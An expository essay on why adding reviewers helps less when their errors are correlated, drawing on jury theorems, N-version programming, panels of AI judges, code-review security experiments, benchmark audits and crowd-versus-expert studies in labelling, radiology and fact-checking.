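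Shared mistakes also limit how much anyone can learn from a unanimous vote. Suppose 2% of an AI system's outputs are faulty, and the evidence on the screen is misleading for 5% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are faulty, and 190 of those look faulty. Of the 9,800 sound ones, 490 also look faulty. If a very large panel unanimously objects to an output, the chance that it is faulty is 190 out of 680, or 28%. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the same vote would make a fault almost certain. The other ten faulty outputs look sound, and the panel would approve them as confidently as the good ones.

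Dietrich and List conclude that if "beyond reasonable doubt" means a probability of guilt above 95%, and the evidence can't support that much confidence even when read perfectly, then even a unanimous jury of ten million could not justify a conviction. In a very large jury, it hardly matters whether the vote is unanimous or only as lopsided as the jurors' competence would predict, because either result shows how an ideal observer would read the evidence, which is all the votes can reveal.

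The model assumes that jurors usually read the evidence correctly, but the majority can also be wrong about an item because most people misread good evidence. For example, a security engineer may easily see a bug that everyone else misses in the same lines of code. The votes would look the same whether the evidence was misread or misleading, but the engineer could correct a misreading from the code alone. If the code is misleading, even the engineer has to look for other evidence, for example by running the program.

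### When large groups still get it right

Correlated errors do not always limit a group's accuracy. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a large group of voters still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between their errors shrinks to zero as the group grows. The voters must also lean towards the truth by some minimum amount. Pivato credits an earlier version of the result, for yes-or-no votes, to Ladha (1992) and extends it to many other voting rules.

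Suppose reviewers work in teams of five whose members always make the same mistakes, but different teams err independently. Each reviewer then shares errors with four of 99 colleagues in a group of 100, and with four of 999 in a group of 1,000. As the group grows, the average covariance between reviewers' errors shrinks towards zero, so a large enough group will be right. It needs five times as many people as a group of independent reviewers would, because each team counts as one reviewer.

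The same is true of the reviewers who sometimes copy the previous vote. Each vote is closely correlated with the few before and after it but hardly at all with votes much further away, so the copying would do little harm if the company collected enough votes.

A common screen is different because it connects every reviewer to every other one. The thousandth reviewer shares as much with the first as the second did, so adding reviewers does not lower the average covariance. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on how much new reviewers share with existing ones. Hiring another hundred people to look at the same evidence in the same way does not bring the average down.

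Pivato shows that the condition can still hold when there is social influence and discussion, if the network of influence isn't too densely connected and nobody is too influential. Negative correlation is even better than independence, since one person's mistake makes the next person less likely to repeat it. Pivato suggests that opposing lawyers and a free press may help produce negative correlation by exposing people to conflicting information and opinions.

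The condition is sufficient for a group to reach the truth, but not necessary. At the imaginary company where reviewers have a 0.9 chance of being right on some items and 0.6 on others, the average covariance never shrinks, yet a large panel still gets everything right because each reviewer's chance of being right is above one half on every item. So a high correlation is a reason to look for items that most reviewers get wrong, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

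### People who never meet can make the same mistakes

Keeping reviewers apart prevents copying, but it does not make their errors independent. Software engineers learned this from *N-version programming*, in which several people write separate programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the output most of them agree on. Engineers hoped each program would have different bugs, so that the others would outvote it when it was wrong. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and its cost long limited its use, but people have begun experimenting with it again now that AI can write programs cheaply.

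Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when some inputs are harder to handle than others. Their result applies just as well to reviewers looking for faults. Let *m* be the miss rate of a particular fault, meaning the proportion of all possible reviewers who would overlook it. If a company picks two reviewers at random and they work separately, the chance that both overlook that fault is m². Averaging over all the faults gives

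chance that both miss = (mean of m)² + variance of m

If reviewers' mistakes were independent, the chance that two of them both miss a fault would be the squared mean. The variance adds to that chance, and it is zero only if every fault is equally hard to notice. The company chose its reviewers independently, but their mistakes are still correlated, even if no reviewer influences another, because they fall on the same difficult faults.

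The extra term can be the larger of the two. Suppose the average miss rate is 20%, so two independent reviewers would both miss 4% of faults. If four-fifths of the faults have a miss rate of 5% and the rest have a miss rate of 80%, the average is still 20%, but the variance is 0.09. Two reviewers then both miss 13% of faults, over three times the 4% expected under independence.

The gap grows with every extra reviewer. If the misses were independent, all ten of ten reviewers would miss about one fault in ten million. With the uneven miss rates, all ten miss about 2% of the faults, nearly all of them from the difficult fifth.

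The any-flag rule still catches difficult faults more often than the majority rule does, because only one reviewer needs to notice them. But it can't catch faults that nobody in the pool would notice. If 3% of faults are like that, the rule would still miss 3% however many reviewers the company added, and the extra reviewers would raise a great many false alarms.

Training can have mixed effects for the same reason. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging several versions of a program can make each more reliable but the set less diverse. Similarly, a shared training course might help each reviewer catch more faults, but they could all end up missing the faults it left out.

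*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. They also gave each program a different set of 200 acceptance tests, because a common set might have removed the same bugs from all of them.

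Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had passed several million tests. The students' programs were excellent individually. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and the worst were right on more than 99%. But they failed on the same cases far more often than independent programs would have, and on some cases eight of the 27 failed.

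If the programs had failed independently, the chance of eight failing together anywhere in the million tests would have been only roughly 1 in 5,000. Even that figure is too high, because it assumes that every program failed on 1% of the cases, which is worse than any of them did.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working alone tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as values at a boundary. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Most of the students had only a few months' work experience, so professionals might have made fewer errors, but it is less clear that those errors would have been more varied. Knight and Leveson cite an earlier report of common faults in about half of the European systems that used redundant software in practice.

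Some of those systems used a version of the any-flag rule. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control traffic around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. That protected against a mistake in either program, but if both produced the same wrong answer, the signals would follow it.

### Panels of AI judges

Some of the most detailed recent measurements come from panels of AI models, which developers use to grade other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

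The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula for the effective number, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%.

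All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. The models all gave the same answer on 319 items, but about 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong, so agreement was a poor guarantee of correctness. On the other 22 items that all nine got wrong, they split between the two wrong labels. Disagreement was still a useful warning, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where the models disagreed.

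Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the answers made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem either. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing one judge improved the panel's accuracy in six cases out of nine.

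The results were similar on other material. On two more collections of sentences, the nine judges were worth 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes, and the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When the judges chose the better of two AI responses, they were worth 1.99 votes. The judges were older models, including GPT-4o, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models. All the tasks were short multiple-choice questions, and the judges' errors might be more or less correlated in code review.

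Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the 22-point shortfall on the first collection to some items being harder than others, but this figure measures difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. Most models can still get a sentence wrong when people find it easy, and that sentence would then be a difficult item for models in Eckhardt and Lee's sense. The low percentage shows that human disagreement is a poor guide to where these models fail together, but it doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause.

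A larger panel does not help much when its reviewers make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models the same three language tasks and found that the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. Another panel of 32, which judged whether online comments were toxic, was worth 1.68.

Those figures are based on scoring every answer as either right or wrong. Li and colleagues also tested how well the panels reproduced the spread of human opinion, such as a 60–30–10 split among the three labels. On the language tasks, the 32 models did this about as accurately as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels would. Li and colleagues project that doubling the panel to 64 models would add the equivalent of at most 0.12 of a label.

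Choosing panel members carefully helped more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models, then replaced one or two models in each. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of error diversity by 25 to 56%. The replacements all ranked 15th or lower in individual accuracy, while the models they replaced ranked in the top six. Several of the strongest models had been making the same mistakes, so a weaker model that made different mistakes was more useful.

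Kohli's comparison of people with AI models cannot detect errors that most people share, because it scored people against the majority of those same people. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice the figure for the models, and suggests that the problem may be specific to AI. But if most of the people misread a sentence, their misreading became the correct answer, and any model that understood the sentence was marked wrong. In the task with only two possible answers, the human majority was right on every item by definition. The comparison shows that people differ from one another more than these models do when the majority's view counts as true. Measuring shared human errors would require answers from some source other than a vote.

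### Telling two birds apart

One example is a set of 108 bird photographs, each showing either an indigo bunting or a blue grosbeak. Thirty-nine online workers each labelled all the photographs. Their average accuracy was about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis say that most workers were wrong on about a third of the pictures, but the correct share seems to be nearer a quarter. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) reports that the majority vote of all 39 workers was wrong on 24.07% of the pictures, or 26 of 108. Because an odd number of workers choosing between two answers cannot tie, those must be exactly the pictures that most workers got wrong.

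Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis used the workers' labels to simulate different ways of voting:

| Voting method | Average votes per picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 1 | 0.637 |
| Majority of 7, stopping once it is decided | 5.3 | 0.723 |
| First answer to lead by 2 | 3.4 | 0.708 |
| First answer to lead by 3 | 6.5 | 0.739 |
| First answer to lead by 4 | 10.0 | 0.755 |

Ten times as many votes raised accuracy only from 64% to 76%. If every picture had been equally difficult, the formula for independent votes would predict about 90% accuracy with a lead of four votes. Using all 39 workers also gives 76%, so the extra 29 votes per picture would have improved accuracy by almost nothing.

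In the simulation, each vote on a picture was drawn independently from the labels that workers had given it. The disappointing result therefore came entirely from differences between the pictures, not from copying or discussion. On one picture that only 36% of workers got right, the verdict named the right bird 24% of the time with a required lead of two votes and 3% of the time with a lead of six. The stricter rule took about 20 votes to reach a verdict on that picture.

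Rules that add votes when people disagree can also collect the most votes where extra votes help least. On a picture that 49% of workers got right, it took 36 votes on average for one answer to lead by six, and that answer was correct only 41% of the time. The same rule took fewer than eight votes on a picture that 90% of workers got right, and the result was almost always correct.

The votes still contained enough information to correct many of the majority's mistakes. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* also tested the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each worker's error rates from the pattern of agreement and gives more weight to workers who seem reliable. It needs no answer key, and it cut the error rate from 24.07% to 15.74%. A method that sorts workers into groups cut it to 11.11%, and the best method compared in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*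 (2015) reached 8.33%. The workers varied widely in ability, and these methods probably worked because some workers could tell the two species apart and agreed with one another often enough for the software to identify them.

The same approach did little to help Kohli's AI judges. On the main set of sentences, the Dawid–Skene method was slightly less accurate than a simple majority, and across all four tasks no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting. The nine models had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, and tended to misjudge the same sentences. Weighting can correct a wrong majority only if some reviewers got the item right and their other votes give a reason to trust them.

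## What does a longer look reveal that a short one cannot?

If adding reviewers no longer improves a company's verdicts, the company can have fewer people look for longer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly a reviewer's competence rises with time, which varies by fault. A misspelt name is as easy to see after five seconds as after an hour, but a program that loses data when two people save at once may look correct until someone runs it.

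### Accuracy as a function of time

Let p(t) be the probability that a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on an item judges it correctly, and let e(t) = p(t) − ½ be the reviewer's edge over guessing. If the company has *T* minutes of reviewer time in total for the item, it can assign n = T / t independent reviewers.

The expected number of correct votes exceeds half the panel by n · e(t). The standard deviation is close to √n / 2 when reviewers are only slightly better than chance. In a large panel, the majority's accuracy depends on the ratio of the two:

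n · e(t) / (√n / 2) = 2 · e(t) · √n = 2 · e(t) · √(T / t)

Since *T* is fixed, the majority is most accurate when e(t) / √t is as large as possible. A longer review therefore makes the majority more accurate only if the edge grows faster than the square root of time. Doubling the review time has to raise the edge by more than 41%, and quadrupling it has to more than double the edge.

The square-root rule is an approximation for large panels of weak reviewers. For better reviewers, the company can divide the value of a vote under the margin rule, (2p − 1) · ln(p / (1 − p)), by the minutes the vote takes. Near chance, that value is about 8e², so the calculation reduces to the square-root rule.

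The best length for a review is often somewhere in the middle. If a weak reviewer gains half of their possible edge in the first ten minutes, half of the remainder in the next ten, and so on, the best review lasts about 18 minutes, by which time the reviewer has 72% of the possible edge. If the reviewer first needs 30 minutes to install the program and learn what it is meant to do, the best length rises to about 63 minutes. The increase is longer than the set-up itself because every extra reviewer would have to repeat the set-up.

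In 2003, the economists Drora Karotkin and Jacob Paroush studied a general version of this tradeoff, which they called a dilemma between quality and quantity. They asked how large a committee should be if enlarging it makes its members less competent.

### Two ways to spend an hour

Suppose a company has one hour to spend on an item. It could pay for one long review or for eleven five-minute checks, with five minutes left over. (A twelfth check would allow ties.) The better choice depends on the kind of fault:

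| Kind of fault | One five-minute check | Majority of eleven such checks | One-hour review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible on the screen | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Needs digging | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

A one-hour review takes as long as twelve five-minute checks, so it is the better use of time only if the edge grows by a factor of more than √12, or about 3.5. The edge rises only from 0.30 to 0.35 for the visible fault, but it rises more than seventeenfold for the hidden one, from 0.02 to 0.35. Matching the one-hour review on the hidden fault would take about 670 five-minute checks, or 56 hours of work.

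Both results for eleven checks assume that the reviewers' errors are independent. In the first case, the quick reviewers would lose their lead if most of them got the same 15% or so of the items wrong.

In the second case, even 0.55 may be too optimistic, because reviewers who can't see a fault usually approve the item rather than guess at random. Suppose half of the items are faulty, and each quick reviewer notices 4% of the faults and never objects to a sound item. Each reviewer is then right 52% of the time. But a majority of eleven would approve almost every faulty item, so its accuracy would fall to 50%. The any-flag rule would do better, catching 36% of the faults and raising overall accuracy to 68%, which is still well short of the long review.

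### Attention and knowledge

A reviewer may overlook a visible fault because they are thinking about something else, or because they wouldn't recognise it however long they looked. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart. They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years' professional experience in software development, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not tell the participants that the study was about security.

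Eighty participants received a version open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into a program's input and the program runs them. The other 66 received a version that failed to reject negative numbers, so an employee could buy minus five days of holiday and receive money for them. Participants could find either flaw from the code on the screen alone. After the review, the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

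| Result | SQL injection | Negative number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found it unprompted | 52 | 14 | 66 |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 | 60 |

A quarter of the people who had missed the flaw found it once they were warned there was something to find. They mostly had the necessary knowledge but hadn't been thinking about security. The warning helped much more with the famous flaw than with the negative number. Among people who had missed the famous flaw, 46% then found it, compared with 13% for the negative number.

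The 60 people who never found the flaw didn't all lack knowledge. When Braz and colleagues asked people why they had missed the negative number, ten mentioned a lack of attention and only six a lack of knowledge or experience. Eight had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability. The warning may not have caused all 20 later finds, because the study had no comparison group that looked a second time without a warning.

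In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem by giving separate groups different instructions from the start. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code with two flaws. The program could write users' private details to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
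|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

A short instruction to focus on security improved the chance of finding the log flaw more than adding many reviewers would. Among eleven people like those in the first group, the chance that at least one would notice the flaw is about 29%. With two people told to focus on security, it is 71%. The 29% figure is very rough, because only one person in the first group found the flaw.

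The checklists made no significant difference, although both contained items that pointed to the two flaws and the shorter one contained nothing irrelevant to the code. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But a checklist can only help someone who can recognize a bad answer. One participant with a checklist considered MD5 and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice". A few others said the list prompted them to look for more information, and one of them searched Google to find out how strong MD5 was. Searches like this take time, but they can give a reviewer the knowledge needed to reach a correct verdict.

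People who spent longer on the review were significantly more likely to find the log flaw, even after Braz and colleagues adjusted for experience and other differences. In the same analysis, review time was not significantly linked to finding the MD5 flaw. This may be because careful readers eventually reach the line that writes to the log, but reviewers who don't know that MD5 is unsafe won't learn it by rereading the name. However, participants chose their own pace, so the link may only reflect more conscientious reviewers taking longer.

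Reviewers often seem to pay little attention to security at work too. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 practitioners about their reviews. Only nine mentioned security when asked what kinds of problem they focused on, but once the survey had brought it up, 111 said they always considered it. The difficulty they mentioned most was a lack of training and knowledge, reported by 44 people. Some pointed out that certain vulnerabilities appear only when the code runs, and that others may be in outside software that the reviewer doesn't see.

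### What later audits found in AI benchmarks

AI developers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. People usually check the items before release. For a few benchmarks, other people have later examined the items more thoroughly, which gives some idea of how much the first check missed.

One of these is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), expert reviewers checked the questions but did not have to verify the reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*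 that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

One official answer was that oganesson was the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only a handful of atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that it may be too reactive to count as noble. A reviewer with five minutes could confirm that oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table and approve the answer without considering these objections.

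The 321 questions were not a random sample of the exam, so the 30% applies only to those subjects. In their own audits, Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, so the voting rule may explain some of the gap between 18% and 30%. The dissenting experts could also be wrong.

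The way the exam's makers chose questions probably made the reviewers' job harder. They kept questions that leading AI models got wrong, and a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. If 3 of every 100 submitted questions had a wrong official answer that no model matched, and models correctly answered 90% of the other 97, the filter would keep the three faulty questions and about ten sound ones. Nearly a quarter of the questions that reached the reviewers would then be faulty.

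The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified had a more careful first check. Each task asks a model to fix a reported problem in real software, and tests that the model can't see determine whether the fix works. A task is unfair if the tests demand something that the description never mentioned. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 experienced developers looked for such flaws in 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers examined each task separately, and OpenAI removed a task if any one of them raised a serious objection. This rule eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the remainder for the benchmark. The article doesn't give the time spent per task, but the developers had to pass a test first and had time to get to know the software, so their reviews were more than cursory.

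A later audit, reported in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), still found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it covered (59.4%). OpenAI selected these from the full 500 because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 26 they checked for features that weren't in the task description.

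The 59.4% flaw rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail a broken task. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed ones, each approved by three developers, would make up 16% of the 500.

In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. A model could solve the problem and still fail because it had chosen another name. Reviewers can easily overlook this when they read the tests beside the original fix, which uses the right name. The flaw becomes obvious when the tests reject a different solution that works. By the time of the audit, OpenAI had 64 attempts at each task, which the first reviewers did not have.

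OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken and the engineers 249, or 27% and 34% of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

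These audits show that faults survived the first human checks, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from extra time. The auditors often had more colleagues or better evidence, and they had a reason to suspect the items. In the code-review experiments, suspicion alone made a large difference.

### How well experts find errors

Even experts with plenty of time can miss errors or disagree about them. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired specialists to check long answers in several fields, to build test material for scalable oversight research. In medicine, they used 319 multiple-choice exam questions, chosen so that a version of GPT-4 had answered 80% of them incorrectly. Two clinicians considered each question. They could search the internet and see the model's answer and reasoning, but not the official answer.

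The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet individually they agreed with the official answers only 51 to 59% of the time. That is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, but poor for half an hour of a doctor's attention. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. Some of those official answers may be wrong, and some of the disagreement may reflect differences between British and American practice, since most of the clinicians worked in Britain and the exam was American.

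Partway through, Recchia and colleagues warned the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician, who answered every question, agreed with the official answers 46% of the time before the warning and 58% after. The nine clinicians who shared the role of second reviewer stayed at 54%. The warning seems to have helped one person who had been trusting the model too much, though practice could also explain the improvement.

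Experts agree more often on some subjects than on others. Two medical reviewers read 2,383 sentences from AI-written arguments about surgery. At least one of them objected to 1,077 sentences, and both objected to 598 of those, or 56%. For arguments about the grammar of Lojban, an invented language with formal rules, the figure was 78%.

Experts did much better on computer programs. Pairs of programmers judged 650 short programs, half of which contained a bug that GPT-4 had failed to spot. Both programmers reached the expected verdict on all but 32 programs, or 95% of the time. They also looked at written explanations of why each program did or didn't work. About half of the explanations that reached the right conclusion had problems in their reasoning, which someone who checked only the conclusion would have missed.

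The programming task was easier in some ways, because there were only two possible verdicts and nobody had chosen the sound programs for their difficulty. But the programmers also had to support each verdict with test cases. They had to give one that the program failed if they thought it was faulty, or four that it passed if they thought it was correct. A colleague can confirm a failed test case in seconds by running the program. After half an hour on a medical question, a clinician often had only an opinion, and another clinician might need another half hour to decide whether to agree with it.

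## What have experiments comparing crowds with experts found?

To compare a crowd with experts, researchers give both the same items and score their answers against some standard of truth. The standard is usually other experts' opinion, because few of these tasks have a better one. A crowd's score therefore mostly measures how well the crowd predicts expert opinion, and the crowd loses marks when it is right and the experts are wrong.

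### Labelling language

Crowds do very well at judging short pieces of ordinary language. For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Ten workers judged every item in each of five tasks.

In one task, workers read 100 news headlines and rated how strongly each expressed six emotions, and how positive or negative it was overall. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. Snow and colleagues measured how well each expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other five, then evaluated groups of workers in the same way. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

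| Rating | One expert | One worker | Ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Positive or negative | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | more than 10 |

Across all seven ratings, it took four workers on average to match one expert, though for fear even ten were not quite enough. The arithmetic behind the effective number of reviewers also describes how these correlations grow with group size. When fitted to the figures for one worker and ten workers, it predicts the other six numbers in the last column to within one, and it suggests that about 15 workers would have matched an expert on fear.

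The workers were cheap. Snow and colleagues paid two dollars in total for 7,000 emotion ratings, which came back in about six hours. (They recorded how long each batch took, not how long a worker spent on each headline.)

Workers did about as well on the other tasks. When ten workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, their majority answer matched the official one 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with one another 91% of the time on one part of that collection of sentence pairs and 96% on another. When workers judged which of two events in a passage happened first, the majority was right 94% of the time.

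In the last task, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the head of the United States or the head of another country. The majority disagreed with the official answer only once, on a passage where the president of Egypt was labeled the head of a company. Nine out of ten workers rejected that label. After Snow and colleagues corrected it, the majority matched the official answers on all 177 passages.

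All these tasks suit a crowd because workers can see everything that matters and any fluent reader has most of the skill required, so an expert on emotion in headlines, for example, has only a small advantage.

### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

Reading a medical scan takes years of training, so researchers in this field pool experts instead of laypeople. Their results are still relevant to redundancy, because a hospital can choose between one good doctor's reading and the combined readings of several. Researchers can also check the readings against outcomes instead of opinion, since it often becomes clear later whether a patient had cancer.

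In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined radiologists' independent decisions about whether to recall patients for more tests after a mammogram. Wolf and colleagues tried a majority vote, a quorum (recall the patient if at least a set number of radiologists would) and a quorum that gave some radiologists more weight. All three caught more cancers and recalled fewer healthy patients than single radiologists did.

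A single reader can seldom reduce false positives and missed diagnoses at the same time. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports that combining readers' decisions reduced both kinds of error on X-rays and magnetic resonance scans of the lower spine.

Pooling doesn't always beat the best doctor in the group, though. In a 2016 paper, Ralf Kurvers and co-authors simulated groups using real doctors' diagnoses of breast and skin cancer. The group tended to beat its best member when the doctors were about equally accurate, but the best member did better alone when their accuracy varied a lot. The spine study found the same pattern.

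Weaker colleagues can outvote the best doctor, just as two quick reviewers can outvote a deep one. Suppose three doctors make independent errors on a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the best of them is right 80% of the time. When the other two both disagree with the best doctor, they either correct a mistake or overrule a correct diagnosis:

| Accuracy of each colleague | Mistakes corrected | Correct diagnoses overruled | Accuracy of the group |
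|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.2% | 12.8% | 74.4% |
| 75% | 11.3% | 5.0% | 86.3% |

The two colleagues break even when each is right two-thirds of the time. If the best doctor were right 90% of the time, each colleague would have to be right 75% of the time to break even.

To use this rule, a hospital has to know how accurate its doctors are. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, a summary of the 2016 paper, recommends making accuracy a key criterion when forming groups, such as the pairs of doctors who read each mammogram, but adds that the researchers still had to work out how to gauge a doctor's accuracy quickly. According to the spine study, a hospital that knows nothing about individual accuracy should still pool its doctors' judgments, because a group is more accurate than its average member even when it is less accurate than its best one, and the hospital can't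 tell who the best one is.

### Checking the news

Two studies published in 2021 asked whether groups of ordinary Americans could do the work of professional fact-checkers, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged as candidates for fact-checking. They recruited 1,128 people on Mechanical Turk, who each rated 20 of the articles from the headline and opening. Half the participants also saw who had published the article. A rating took 35.7 seconds on average. Three professional fact-checkers separately researched the same 207 articles, spending up to half an hour on each.

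The three professional fact-checkers often disagreed. All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49.3% of the time, and the average correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy ratings was 0.62. The crowd ratings gave equal weight to Democrats and Republicans. With eight people who could see the publisher's name, the crowd's average rating had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly below 0.62. With 22 people, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly above 0.62.

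This comparison flatters the crowd. The 0.62 is the correlation between one fact-checker and another, while the 0.66 is between the crowd and the average of three. An average is easier to agree with, because the fact-checkers' individual quirks partly cancel out. If *r* is the correlation between any two fact-checkers, and their ratings are equally spread out, a fourth fact-checker just like them would have a correlation with the average of the first three of

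√3 · r / √(1 + 2r)

which is 0.72 when *r* is 0.62. The crowd of 22 was therefore somewhat worse than one more professional would have been. That is still impressive for about 13 minutes of untrained people's time, spent on headlines and opening lines.

Allen and colleagues also tested how well the crowd's average rating separated true articles from the rest, taking the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct. Given one article of each kind, a crowd of 26 that knew the publisher rated the true one higher 86% of the time. Larger crowds were hardly any better. When the researchers turned the ratings into yes-or-no verdicts, the crowd was right on 82.6% of the articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed and 74.2% of the others. Since adding people had almost stopped helping, some of the crowd's errors on the articles where the fact-checkers agreed were probably majority-wrong items.

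Godel, Sanderson and colleagues gave the crowd a harder test in *Moderating with the Mob* (2021). Every day they took the most popular article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites (left-leaning, right-leaning and neither). About 90 adults and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication. The study collected 12,883 judgements from the crowd on 135 articles.

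Sanderson and Tucker (2021), two of the researchers, report the results in *A Modest Ox*, an article for a general audience. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Crowds using simple voting rules stayed below 63%, and crowds of only politically knowledgeable people reached 64%. Most attempts to combine the votes with machine learning did no better. Two reached 68%, on a set of articles where the figure for a single fact-checker was 69.4%. That gap is at most two articles, but the best two of many attempts tend to do worse on new articles.

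Sanderson and Tucker point to several differences that might explain why the studies disagree, including the choice of articles. Theirs all came from sites known for publishing false stories, while Facebook's list included mainstream outlets. In preliminary research, they found that ordinary people judge mainstream articles much more accurately. A reader can do fairly well on a mixed list by trusting whatever looks like professional journalism, but this doesn't help when every article comes from an unreliable site. The publisher's name alone can't explain much of the difference, because it raised the correlation in Allen and colleagues' study by only 0.03 to 0.06. Readers may be able to recognise a dubious story from its headline.

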